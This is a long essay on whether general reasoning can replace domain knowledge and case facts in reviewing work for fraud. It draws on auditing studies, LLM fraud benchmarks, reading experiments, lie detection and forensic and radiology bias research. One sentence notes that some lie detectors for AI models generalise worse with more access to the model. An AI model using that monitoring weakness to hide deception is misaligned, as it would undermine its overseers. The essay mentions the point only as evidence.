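The SEC examined and investigated Madoff several times, but its own inspector general reported in 2009 that the staff had never verified his trades with an independent third party. The staff questioned Madoff and obtained records from him, which his employees had fabricated. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that holds US shares for brokers, so they could have checked the trades there. He later said he had expected them to call the clearing house and expose him. They did not, and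 the scheme lasted until December 2008, when he confessed to his sons.

Markopolos had less access to Madoff than the SEC did but got closer to the truth. The SEC's staff mainly got Madoff's own account from their extra access, while Markopolos checked that account against facts Madoff did not control. Both cases are famous because the frauds collapsed, so we can't tell from them how often a direct enquiry would expose a fraud.

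### Language models reading company filings

Language models can read every page a company publishes, which few investors and not all auditors do. *AuditAgent* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much fraud the models can find in those pages. The researchers collected 1,570 fraud cases disclosed by China's securities regulator, along with the companies' reports for the period of the fraud and the two periods before it. The models had to describe what was false, and the researchers compared their answers with the regulator's findings.

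DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified 26.2% of the fraudulent issues on its own. When a system directed it to the accounts that fraudsters most often falsify, such as goodwill and money owed by customers, it identified 28.9%. Some of these matches may have been lucky, because a model that always flags money owed by customers will often be right about companies that have committed fraud. The researchers prioritised recall over precision and tested only companies that had committed fraud, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

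*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) contains three tests built from SEC enforcement cases involving 84 companies. In one, a model classifies a passage from a company's original filing as misleading or not. In another, it classifies a description of the fraud from the later investigation as one of five types, such as recording revenue too early or delaying expenses. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

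| Model | Recognised a misleading passage | Identified the type of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 32B with extended reasoning | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 32B without extended reasoning | 5.8% | 43.4% |

In the third test, models compared a company's explanation of its profits with the original and corrected figures and decided whether the explanation was right. Every model scored at least 97%, but the explanation was wrong in every case, so a model that always rejected it would have scored 100%. The models did much worse when they had to explain what had happened themselves.

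The scores for identifying the type of fraud are also less impressive than they look, because a model that always chose the most common type would have been right 37% of the time. The models already had the investigators' findings, so their errors reflect weak accounting knowledge or unclear categories rather than missing records. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both classified fictitious newspaper sales as revenue-timing fraud, apparently because the definition of that type includes the words "fictitious sales".

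The low scores on misleading passages are harder to interpret because all 294 passages came from fraudulent filings. Qwen's 24.5% may reflect better judgment or just a greater tendency to flag passages.

A reviewer can also reach a correct verdict for reasons that have little to do with the fraud. One passage, from Premier Financial Bancorp, gave the bank group's total assets as $62 million but its loans as $332 million. GPT-5.5 called the passage misleading because loans are assets and can't exceed the total. The discrepancy may have been just a misprint. The fraud consisted of fictitious loans and concealed losses, which the passage did not mention.

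In another passage, Tribune Company, a newspaper and broadcasting group, attributed a 2% rise in revenue in 2002 to improvements in publishing, broadcasting and online business. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the passage not misleading. According to the enforcement record, two of the group's newspapers had been inflating their paid circulation. Liu and colleagues attribute such misses to the models' tendency to check for false statements but not for omissions. However, an honest newspaper group could have published the same sentences, so a model that flagged them would have had to flag many honest companies too. To establish the fraud, a reviewer would have needed to know how many copies readers had paid for.

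## Whether general reasoning ability makes up for missing knowledge

A reader of Tribune's filing might not have known two things needed to uncover the circulation fraud. One was that advertisers pay more to reach more paying readers, which gives newspaper managers a reason to exaggerate circulation. Anyone can learn that from a textbook, and a clever reader might work it out. The other, which isn't in any textbook, was how many copies people had actually paid for in 2002.

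The idea that a good enough reasoner can manage without context therefore combines two claims: that reasoning can replace domain knowledge, and that it can replace the facts of the case. Reviewers can often work out domain knowledge from what they already know. Someone who has never worked in shipping can calculate that a voyage of 10,000 nautical miles at 15 knots takes about 28 days, and so doubt a log that shows the ship arriving in 12. But Tribune's true circulation was a fact of the case, and a reader could not have calculated it this way.

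Some facts about a case are public, such as the size of the options market, which Harry Markopolos compared with Bernard Madoff's supposed trades. A reviewer who looks up such facts is adding context, and reasoning only helps the reviewer decide what to look up.

To test whether general reasoning ability makes up for missing domain knowledge, researchers have to measure both in the same people, because people who reason well also tend to know more. They measure reasoning ability with problems that require little specialised knowledge. If it makes up for missing knowledge, it should help people most when they know least about the subject.

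### Ability and knowledge among auditors

In *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, Bonner and Lewis (1990) tested auditors on several kinds of knowledge and on general problem-solving ability, then gave them several audit tasks. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and ability explained the differences between auditors better than experience did. An auditor with twenty years of experience may have had very little practice at a particular task, so an editor or audit firm choosing reviewers by seniority has only a weak guide to what they know.

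Ability can help an auditor both solve the problem at hand and learn more from earlier work. Robert Libby and Hun-Tong Tan reanalysed Bonner and Lewis's data in 1994 with a model that separated these two effects, and found that their relative importance differed from task to task.

An auditor whose reasoning ability helped them learn a great deal about banks will do well at auditing banks. That knowledge won't help them much on their first morning at a shipping company, where they have to rely on reasoning ability alone.

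Hunter (1986) combined a dozen studies of ordinary jobs that measured performance objectively, by having people carry out samples of their work. General cognitive ability predicted their performance slightly better than it predicted success in training. But much of its predictive power came through job knowledge. Able people knew more about their jobs, and people who knew more did them better. These results are a good reason to hire able people and train them, but a much weaker reason to ask an able outsider to review unfamiliar work.

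Knowledge also helps more with some tasks than others. Bonner (1990) studied how auditors judge two risks when planning their work. The first is that a company's own controls will miss a material error, and the second is that the auditor's comparisons between figures will miss it too. Task-specific knowledge helped auditors judge the second risk but not the first. An auditor can perhaps assess controls by following a standard list of questions, but has to know what normally causes an odd relationship between two figures to make sense of it.

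*Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors* (Hammersley, 2003), a doctoral dissertation, provides the most direct evidence on auditors reviewing work outside their field. Hammersley gave industry-specialist auditors a case with a seeded misstatement. Each clue looked harmless alone, but together they formed a pattern that pointed to the misstatement. Some auditors received every clue, and others received only some, as often happens when members of an audit team each see part of a company. Some auditors specialised in the case's industry, and the others specialised in a different one.

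Auditors working in their own industry could fill in an incomplete pattern. They had a better idea of what might be wrong and proposed tests that would check for it efficiently. Auditors from another industry did not recognise what the pattern implied even when it was complete. According to Hammersley's 2006 article on the research, an incomplete pattern made them rate the risk of misstatement higher, but the tests they proposed did not focus on the actual misstatement.

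Suppose a builder's projects are running late, its unbilled revenue is rising, and its estimates of the cost to finish each project are falling. Builders often record revenue in proportion to the share of a project's total cost they have already spent. A construction specialist would therefore suspect that managers are understating the remaining costs to make projects look nearly complete, and would ask site engineers for their own estimates. A banking specialist given the same facts may feel uneasy but might respond by checking more invoices, all of which could be genuine.

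The banking specialist in this example could in principle look up how builders record revenue and work out the rest. Hammersley's mismatched specialists were also trained auditors with expertise of their own, and they missed the pattern even with the full set of clues in front of them. Better reasoning or more study might have prevented this, but in practice their general auditing skill did not make up for their unfamiliarity with the industry.

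### Good readers who don't know baseball

Experiments on reading allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can find people who read well but know little about a subject, and people who read poorly but know a lot about it. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave 64 pupils aged about 12 to 14 a 625-word account of half an inning of baseball. They chose the pupils from 624 at one school and formed four groups of 16, one for each combination of good or poor reading comprehension and high or low scores on a test of baseball knowledge. After each part of the story, the pupils moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, then retold it in words.

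| Reading comprehension | Baseball knowledge | Ideas retold, of 197 | Correct moves, of 40 | Mistaken moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | 131.5 | 31.4 | 0.1 |
| Poor | High | 113.8 | 27.5 | 0.7 |
| Good | Low | 68.4 | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| Poor | Low | 48.4 | 13.9 | 3.6 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew baseball retold about two thirds more of a baseball story than good readers who did not. They found no significant effect of reading ability, and concluded that knowledge could compensate for poor reading.

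Mark Seidenberg and Molly Farry-Thorn reject this conclusion in *Some context on context* (Seidenberg Reading, 2020). They argue that reading ability may have had an effect that the experiment missed, since groups of 16 are too small to reveal a modest difference. Recht and Leslie had also excluded children with very weak vocabularies, which made the good and poor readers more alike. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn conclude that the experiment provides no evidence about the relative importance of knowledge and reading skill.

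Judging by the published averages, reading ability probably helped, but only about a third as much as knowledge. Good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers, while pupils who knew baseball retold about 64 more than those who did not. Recht and Leslie's test for an effect of reading ability pooled eight measures, but on correct moves alone, the gap between good and poor readers was 4.4. Given how much the scores varied, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

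Reading ability helped pupils who didn't know baseball about as much as it helped those who did. Good readers retold 20 more ideas than poor readers in the first group and 18 more in the second, as we'd expect if ability and knowledge each added something separately. Good readers who didn't know baseball were still far behind pupils who did, and at this rate would have needed more than three times their advantage over poor readers to catch up.

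An earlier experiment by Barbara Taylor, which Recht and Leslie cite, conflicts with this result. Her good and poor readers, aged about eight or nine, recalled a familiar text equally well, but the good readers recalled more of an unfamiliar one, so general ability helped most where knowledge was scarce. Recht and Leslie suggest that even children who know little about baseball have some idea of how it works, so reading ability had less missing knowledge to make up for.

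Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, compared children who knew a lot about soccer but differed in general aptitude. The lower-aptitude children recalled about as much important information from a soccer text as the higher-aptitude children and made as many relevant inferences. This agrees with Recht and Leslie that people of ordinary ability can do well in a field they know, but it doesn't show how well someone of exceptional ability would do in a field they know nothing about.

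A reviewer has to notice what is wrong, which is harder than remembering a story. Hahn and Kellogg (2018) describe a 1979 experiment by Chiesi and colleagues that comes closer to the reviewer's task. People listened to short descriptions of baseball games and later had to say whether a description had changed. Those who knew more about baseball detected more changes, especially ones that affected what the players were trying to achieve. Someone who doesn't know the game has little reason to notice that a runner is now on second base instead of third.

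### Science questions and access to the web

Unlike the children reading about baseball, reviewers can usually look things up. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, which measured how much looking things up helps. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

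Skilled people from outside the relevant field answered 34% of questions correctly after spending an average of over 30 minutes on each with unrestricted web access, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised their own mistake.

If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means they know 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means they know 53%. Half an hour of searching and thinking therefore closed only a small part of the gap between a clever outsider and an expert. The gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions because the writers were trying to make questions that people couldn't answer by searching. But reviewers face a similar problem when a fault depends on a convention that specialists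 rarely write down.

Language models have since overtaken both groups on these questions. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. In 2024, OpenAI reported scores of about 78% for its reasoning model o1 and about 70% for experts it had recruited. Leading models now score above 90%.

Models learn a lot of science in training, so their scores reflect both knowledge and reasoning, and this progress doesn't show that reasoning can replace domain knowledge. GPT-4 already had broad scientific knowledge, and reasoning models did much better than GPT-4 partly because they could work through a problem in many steps. A clever outsider with web access may have known too little to know what to search for, while a model already has much of that knowledge.

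A generalist reviewer who once needed a physicist to explain a convention can now ask a model, and will often get a good answer. But a GPQA question contains every fact about the case that an expert needs to answer it, while a company's accounts may omit facts that a reviewer needs. Recent models score low on passages from fraudulent filings, which is a reason to doubt that expert knowledge is all a reviewer lacks.

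### Judging people without the facts

People who have all the relevant general knowledge can still fail to understand something if they are missing facts. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe an experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson in which students heard a passage about balloons, a closed window, an electrical wire and a man whose voice would not carry. The students knew the words but couldn't make sense of the story. Other students, who first saw a picture of the situation, understood and remembered the passage better. Seeing the picture only afterwards helped no more than never seeing it.

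The students knew enough about balloons and electricity to follow the story, but while listening they also needed to know how the objects in it were arranged. A reviewer who receives the records after forming a view of the manuscript may have to reread it to benefit from them.

Research on lie detection shows how well people judge honesty without background knowledge. In a typical experiment, participants watch a short recording of a stranger and decide whether the stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

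The judges recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They mistook the other 39% of truths for lies, so their detection rate was only 8 points higher than their false alarm rate.

If some people could reason their way past the missing facts, they should score well above the rest. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of how much individual judges differed in their ability to detect lies. Scores clustered around 54%. The best judges scored about 75%, no higher than the top scores expected if that many people were guessing. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

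*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) uses four meta-analyses to compare two possible explanations for such poor results. Judges may rely on the wrong signs, or liars may give off few reliable ones. Judges do have questionable habits, such as strongly associating lying with appearing incompetent. But the analyses suggest that accuracy would improve more if liars behaved less like honest people than if judges learned which signs to trust. The problem lies mainly in the evidence, so even a very perceptive judge of these recordings would find few reliable signs of lying.

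In ten studies published in 2010, Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw gave judges background information about the situation a person was discussing. In nine of the studies, only this information varied, so differences in the speakers' behavior can't explain the results. The judges detected deception significantly better than chance, according to a passage by the researchers quoted in Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010). Reid trains interrogators and has a commercial interest in the idea that investigators can detect lies.

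In Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), Levine says that lie-detection accuracy can reach 75% with useful context. He also cites a 2001 study in which students judged interviews about campus issues. They did little better than chance when the campus was unfamiliar, but were right 69% of the time when it was their own. The improvement probably came from knowing the campus, not from better reasoning.

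Context can help expose a lie by showing that a claim is unlikely. Suppose a student who has won money in a quiz says she knew the answers from school. A stranger can only consider whether she sounds sincere, but someone who knows that almost nobody answers those questions correctly has good reason to doubt the same statement, delivered in the same way.

Telling judges that most people in the situation lie helps them differently, by giving them a base rate rather than information about the particular speaker. In an experiment by Street and colleagues, people learned how often certain signs accompanied honest statements, then learned either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. People leaned towards the answer they had been led to expect when the signs were uninformative, but this expectation had little or no effect when the signs were informative.

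Relying on an expectation is sensible and can raise average accuracy if the expectation is correct, but it can also lead people to accuse honest speakers. In *Beyond 50%*, O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024) studied adults judging children's accounts of an event. Adults who were given background on the event and on possible coaching by an adult were accurate well above chance, but specific details of the coaching also made them too ready to suspect a lie.

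### Why asking questions helps

Someone who can question a speaker can obtain new facts, which rewatching a recording can't provide. Levine and colleagues tested this in 2014 with students who had played a trivia game for money and had a chance to cheat when the experimenter left the room. An expert interviewer then asked the students whether they had cheated and judged all 33 correctly. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and judged 98% of them correctly.

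To test whether the experts were simply unusually good at reading people, Levine and colleagues showed recordings of the interviews to ordinary students. The students were right 79% of the time about the first expert's interviews and 94% of the time about a sample of the other experts' interviews. Much of the experts' advantage therefore came from their questions, which drew out statements that people with no special talent could use to tell cheats from honest players.

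The 54% figure comes from different experiments with different lies, so the gap between 54% and 94% doesn't show exactly how much questioning helps. The experts also knew how the game worked and how someone could cheat at it, so they had context as well as the freedom to ask questions. A student who has cheated in a quiz is also less prepared, and has less to lose, than an executive who has spent years concealing a fraud.

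A question can distinguish honest people from liars even if neither group looks nervous. Suppose, in an invented example, that two players who cheated together have agreed to say that they worked out the answers by discussing them. An interviewer separates the players and asks each which answer they discussed longest. If 90% of honest pairs and 50% of cheating pairs would give matching replies, the interviewer can judge 70% of pairs correctly from this one question when half the pairs have cheated. With three independent questions of the same kind, the interviewer can judge about 80% correctly. Honest and cheating pairs would both say that they discussed the answers, so an interviewer who relied on that story alone would be right only 50% of the time.

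The interviewer has to reason about what to ask, because most questions would be less useful. The players would all give the same answer if asked whether they were telling the truth. A good question is easy for honest people to answer and hard for liars, and preferably the interviewer can check the answer against something the liars don't control. Levine's students could judge the recordings without knowing how to devise such questions because the interviewer had already devised them.

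Reasoning can also help reviewers notice that something needs explaining. Nick Brown didn't need to know any cardiology to suspect the repeating blood test values in the stem cell trial, because long runs of repeated measurements are suspicious in any field. The few audit partners who consistently detected fraud in Paul Johnson's experiment seem to have used a general habit of asking what managers would gain from a false figure.

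Hammersley's results conflict with this, since her mismatched specialists also had general auditing skills, which helped them little. The kind of anomaly may explain the difference. Copied rows and impossible percentages break rules that hold everywhere, whereas a combination of late projects and falling cost estimates looks odd only to people who know how builders behave. The mismatched specialists could tell that the risk was higher but not which test would settle the matter. If so, general reasoning works well for detecting carelessness and crude forgery, but less well for fraud designed by someone who knows the industry.

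But these studies did not test the same people on both kinds of anomaly, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

### The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a working paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large US company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, randomly choosing which teams received it first. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, and the most productive scientists gained far more than the rest.

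Economists had been looking for evidence of this kind. The paper won praise in The Wall Street Journal from two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, and David Autor, a leading researcher on technology and work. The press covered it widely before any journal had published it.

Acemoglu and Autor were well qualified to judge whether the experiment's design supported its conclusions. If a company really does choose at random which teams get a tool first, comparing them with the teams still waiting is a sound way to measure the tool's effect. But the comparison can be sound even if the data are invented, so an economist can check every equation in such a paper without learning whether the company exists.

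In January 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and Autor. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had not heard of could have achieved such large gains. The two economists could not resolve these doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review.

Someone who knows the field could also have pointed out that few companies employ a thousand materials scientists, and that a company making such progress would probably have attracted attention from competitors, suppliers and former employees. According to the paper, the company began introducing its tool in May 2022, when researchers had only recently begun to publish AI models that generate new materials. A secretive company might have been ahead of everyone else, so none of this could prove that the data were unreliable, but it made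 the paper's account much less likely and gave the economists a reason to ask where the data had come from.

MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where the student had posted it, and said the student was no longer at the university.

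The computer scientist knew enough about materials research to find the story odd, so he did not need to be a better reasoner than Acemoglu or Autor to see the problem. MIT could question its own student and ask for the data. This one case doesn't show that specialists reliably notice such problems, though. Many people who knew about materials research presumably read the paper or the press coverage in the months before MIT's announcement, and most raised no public objection. The two economists were also commenting on a new working paper, so they may have read it less sceptically than a journal referee would.

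MIT declined to publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence MIT based its conclusion on, or whether a careful enough reader could have found proof in the paper itself.

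## When added context makes reviewers worse

Added context sometimes makes human reviewers less accurate, although Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner never does worse with more information. Reviewers who know what answer to expect may read it into unclear evidence. The person under review may offer an explanation that steers reviewers away from the fault, or supply so many records that they never reach the one that matters. Trained software can also do worse with more information. For example, some lie detectors for AI models transfer less well to new situations when they have more access to the model.

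### Fingerprint examiners who reversed their own decisions

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American who had nothing to do with the attack. Several other experts confirmed the match, and it led to his arrest before the FBI acknowledged the error.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to test five working examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at an unknown time in the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that he or she had declared a definite match in 2000. A colleague then gave the examiner the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched. The examiners could take as long as they liked and were told to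 ignore the background and judge only the prints.

Of the five examiners, one again called the prints a match, three now called them a definite non-match, and one decided there was too little information to tell. Two other experts, who had heard no story about the prints, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Five people are too few to show how often this happens, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The story was also extreme, because it practically gave away the answer, and no comparison group looked at its old prints again without a story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves for no obvious reason. *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) analysed retests of six experts and put their consistency at 89%. At that rate, four or more of the five examiners would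 change their minds by chance less than once in 1,000 such experiments, so the story almost certainly had an effect.

Milder stories seem to influence examiners less. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a follow-up in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Examiners who are 89% consistent would change 11% of their judgments without hearing any story, so the stories may explain only about 6 of the 17 percentage points.

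Researchers have found similar effects outside fingerprinting. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Nine of the 11 studies in which practitioners or trainees received information about the suspect or the crime found that the information influenced their conclusions. The effect depends on how clear the evidence is. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, emotional stories made students more likely to see a match between ambiguous prints, but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't.

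### When a confession counts twice

A confession is good evidence of guilt, so it isn't obvious that a fingerprint examiner should ignore one. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, cites a commentary's argument that such information may even make examiners' decisions more accurate. His own answer depends on whether the information is task-relevant.

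Let *E* be what the examiner sees in the two prints, *H* the hypothesis that they come from the same finger, and *A* the hypothesis that they don't. A piece of context *C* is *task-relevant* if it changes how likely *E* is under either hypothesis:

*P*(*E* | *H*, *C*) ≠ *P*(*E* | *H*) or *P*(*E* | *A*, *C*) ≠ *P*(*E* | *A*)

A fingerprint examiner needs to know if a print came from a curved bottle, because the print may look distorted even if the suspect left it. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but it doesn't change how similar two prints from the same finger look. The confession is therefore task-irrelevant for the examiner, even if it matters to the jury.

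A fingerprint examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed may accept a weaker resemblance as a match. Thompson estimated how much this weakens a match as evidence, using data from a large accuracy test. In his model, examiners declare a match when the similarity of two prints exceeds a threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average for prints from different people. The examiners' threshold in the test was 2.97, and a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cuts this ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2 cuts it to about 39.

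Suppose, as Thompson does, that an eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. If half of all suspects are guilty and the examiner works independently at the higher threshold, about 1 in 1,300 of the suspects identified by both the eyewitness and the examiner is innocent. If the examiner hears about the eyewitness and lowers the threshold to 2, about 1 in 100 is innocent. The jury doesn't know that the threshold has moved, so it will treat the two identifications as independent even though the eyewitness's influenced the examiner's.

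Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because the examiner may be right more often while the court is wrong more often. A journal editor can create the same problem by showing a second referee the first one's report. The second referee's verdict may well improve, but if the two verdicts match, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Management's explanation of the figures

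In an audit, the context often comes from the people under suspicion. *Effects of framing on auditor decisions*, by Johnson, Jamal and Berryman, describes how managers can word their account of a company in ways that influence the auditor's decisions. The paper calls such an account a frame.

Jamal, Johnson and Berryman (1995), in *Detecting Framing Effects in Financial Statements*, gave 24 audit partners four cases, each containing a fraud masked by a misleading description from management. Some partners considered alternative interpretations of the figures and saw through the description in all four cases, but they did not add up the questionable items as auditing standards required, and they missed all four frauds. The partners who followed the standard procedure also saw through the descriptions, added up the items and detected every fraud.

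An auditor can distrust management and still miss fraud. For example, a hypothetical company reports a profit of $10 million, and its auditor treats any misstatement above $500,000 as material. Management has booked one sale early, postponed a repair bill and lowered two estimates of unpaid debts. Each change adds $200,000 to profit and comes with a reasonable explanation. Together they inflate profit by $800,000, but an auditor who assesses them one at a time can doubt all four explanations and still pass each item as too small to matter.

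The experiment doesn't show how much management's descriptions lowered detection, because every case included a description. The researchers also didn't assign the partners to an approach, so those who added up the items may have been better auditors already. The numbers of partners and cases match those in Paul Johnson's 2001 experiment, so the two papers may describe the same sessions.

More records can also mean more distractions. If each of 100 honest entries has a 1% chance of looking odd, an auditor who reads them all has a 63% chance of finding at least one harmless oddity, which takes time to clear up. Managers could also add distractions on purpose. *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009) describes two "baiting tactics", diversionary statements and distracting errors, that a company could use to keep auditors away from the error that matters.

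### Medical scans with and without a history

Medicine has much better evidence that context helps. Doctors who order a scan usually give the radiologist some of the patient's history, and researchers can show radiologists the same scans with and without it. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests both ways. Accuracy rose overall, and no article found a significant fall. The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used real histories than in the six that used made-up ones.

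A newer review, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020), covers 20 studies with a median quality score of 4 out of 9. The table shows results from four of them.

| Scans | Added context | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 X-rays of various kinds | Request form and patient's chart | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50 X-rays of injured limbs | Exact site of the symptoms | Correct readings | 72% | 80% |
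| 226 foot X-rays | Drawing of where it hurt | Detection rate | 67% | 73% |
| 226 foot X-rays | Drawing of where it hurt | False alarm rate | 7% | 6% |
| 247 chest X-rays | General history | Overall performance | No significant difference | No significant difference |

If a history only made radiologists more willing to report a problem, their detection rate and false alarm rate would rise together and their AUROC would stay about the same. The first result in the table is therefore a gain in accuracy. The result for foot X-rays is also a gain in accuracy, because readers found more fractures without raising more false alarms.

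Other histories did make readers more likely to report problems. In a small experiment with chest X-rays, readers detected 38% of abnormalities with an unrelated history and 84% with one that hinted at the abnormality. In all nine of their false alarms, the history had suggested the abnormality they reported. In another study, four radiologists read children's chest X-rays that were hard to classify. When a false history suggested a lung infection, they reported more signs of disease on the X-rays of healthy children, but no more on those of sick ones. In a third study, reports became less accurate in three of the five cases where the request contained wrong information.

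More demanding tests give less support to the idea that knowing a patient's history improves accuracy. Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 22 studies, and Radiology Business reports that performance with a history improved on every measure in 15 of them and fell in one. But in the more recent studies, which took account of where on the scan readers saw a problem, a history raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and overall performance did not change significantly.

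Even a higher AUROC can be misleading, because the history itself helps to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A radiologist who ignored an ultrasound scan and copied the result of an earlier mammogram would seem good at reading ultrasound. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) tested for this in women with breast symptoms. The AUROC for ultrasound was 4.6% higher when readers could see the mammogram. When the researchers combined each ultrasound reading with the mammogram result, whether or not the reader had seen it, the difference in accuracy was much smaller. Most of the apparent gain had come from the mammogram, and a doctor could have had that part of the gain by receiving the two results separately.

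Earlier images of the same patient don't reliably help either. *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* found no difference in accuracy in four of the five studies that compared AUROCs. In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, a study of 612 radiologists, readers with earlier mammograms were better at recognising normal cases but worse at detecting cancers. The cases with and without earlier images came from different women, so this may partly reflect which cancers were harder to see, but we'd also expect it if old images reassured the readers.

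Radiologists also have more reason to use context than fingerprint examiners do. A radiologist who advises on a diagnosis can reasonably combine the patient's history with the scan. But a court will combine a fingerprint examiner's conclusion with the other evidence, so that conclusion is most useful if the other evidence hasn't already influenced it.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists use a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking* to give examiners the context they need while limiting its influence. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners study the evidence from the crime scene and record its features before they see the material from the suspect. They can then revise their first analysis only within limits, and they must document any changes.

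According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners should start with the evidence itself, then receive other information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing what investigators think happened. Examiners should not receive task-irrelevant information at all, but they often do. *Biased and Biasing* reports that over 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

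Suppose police find a fingerprint on a bottle after a burglary and arrest a man who confesses. A case manager who won't compare the prints keeps the file. The examiner first receives the print from the bottle and is told the type of surface and how the print was made visible. She marks ten features, such as places where a ridge ends or forks, and records that eight are clear and two are doubtful.

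The case manager then gives her the suspect's print. Seven of the eight clear features agree and one doesn't. She also notices two more possible points of agreement in a smudged area she had passed over. If she had started with both prints side by side, she might have counted nine points of agreement and blamed the mismatch on the bottle's curve. But she had already recorded the mismatched feature as clear, and her notes show that she saw the two extra points only after she knew what to look for. She can still argue that the curve explains the mismatch, but anyone who checks her work can see that she thought of this after seeing the suspect's print.

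The examiner records the comparison as inconclusive. The confession goes to the detectives and the court, who can weigh it against her honest finding. A second examiner then repeats the comparison without seeing her conclusion, because their agreement would mean much less if the second examiner knew it. In the Mayfield case, experts who knew the FBI had declared a match confirmed it, and the match was mistaken.

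The procedure is harder to follow when people see the evidence and its context together. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how crime scene investigators could apply the procedure in practice.

In a radiology experiment described in Castillo's review, nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their accuracy score was 0.745 when they read the patient's history before looking at the X-ray, 0.693 when they read it afterwards, and 0.675 with no history. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so the history helped only when it came first. A reviewer who always sees the evidence before any context may therefore lose much of the benefit of that context.

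### What to show a reviewer, and when

The two findings are compatible if the context given first shows reviewers where to look or how to interpret the evidence, without revealing what others have concluded. The drawing of where a foot hurt was context of this kind, and it raised the detection rate without adding false alarms. A confession or a colleague's verdict mainly leads reviewers to expect a particular answer. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of context in different orders, so this rule is a reasonable but untested inference.

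For a clinical trial like the stem cell study, an editor could start by giving a reviewer the manuscript, the registered plan, the patient data and a note on how each hospital recorded its measurements. Specific questions would also help, such as whether every patient met the age limit. In one study in Castillo's review, radiologists mentioned the position of a child's feeding tube in 95% of reports when the request asked about it, but in only 31% when it didn't, even though the tube was the reason for the X-ray. A neutral question directs attention without suggesting an answer, whereas telling the reviewer that the data look invented could lead them to mistake ordinary irregularities for signs of fraud.

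Reviewers should write down any problems before hearing the researchers' explanation. The explanation may be true, since merging hospital files can create repeated rows, so reviewers still need to hear it and, if possible, check it against the hospitals' original files. Auditors can likewise add up the questionable items before hearing management's explanation for each.

The editor can withhold other reviewers' verdicts and any rumours about the researchers until the reviewer has given a final opinion. The editor may still need a researcher's history of false data to decide which trials to investigate, but can consider it separately. If the reviewer drops an objection during the review, the written record will show whether they did so because of a new fact or just because someone else was confident.

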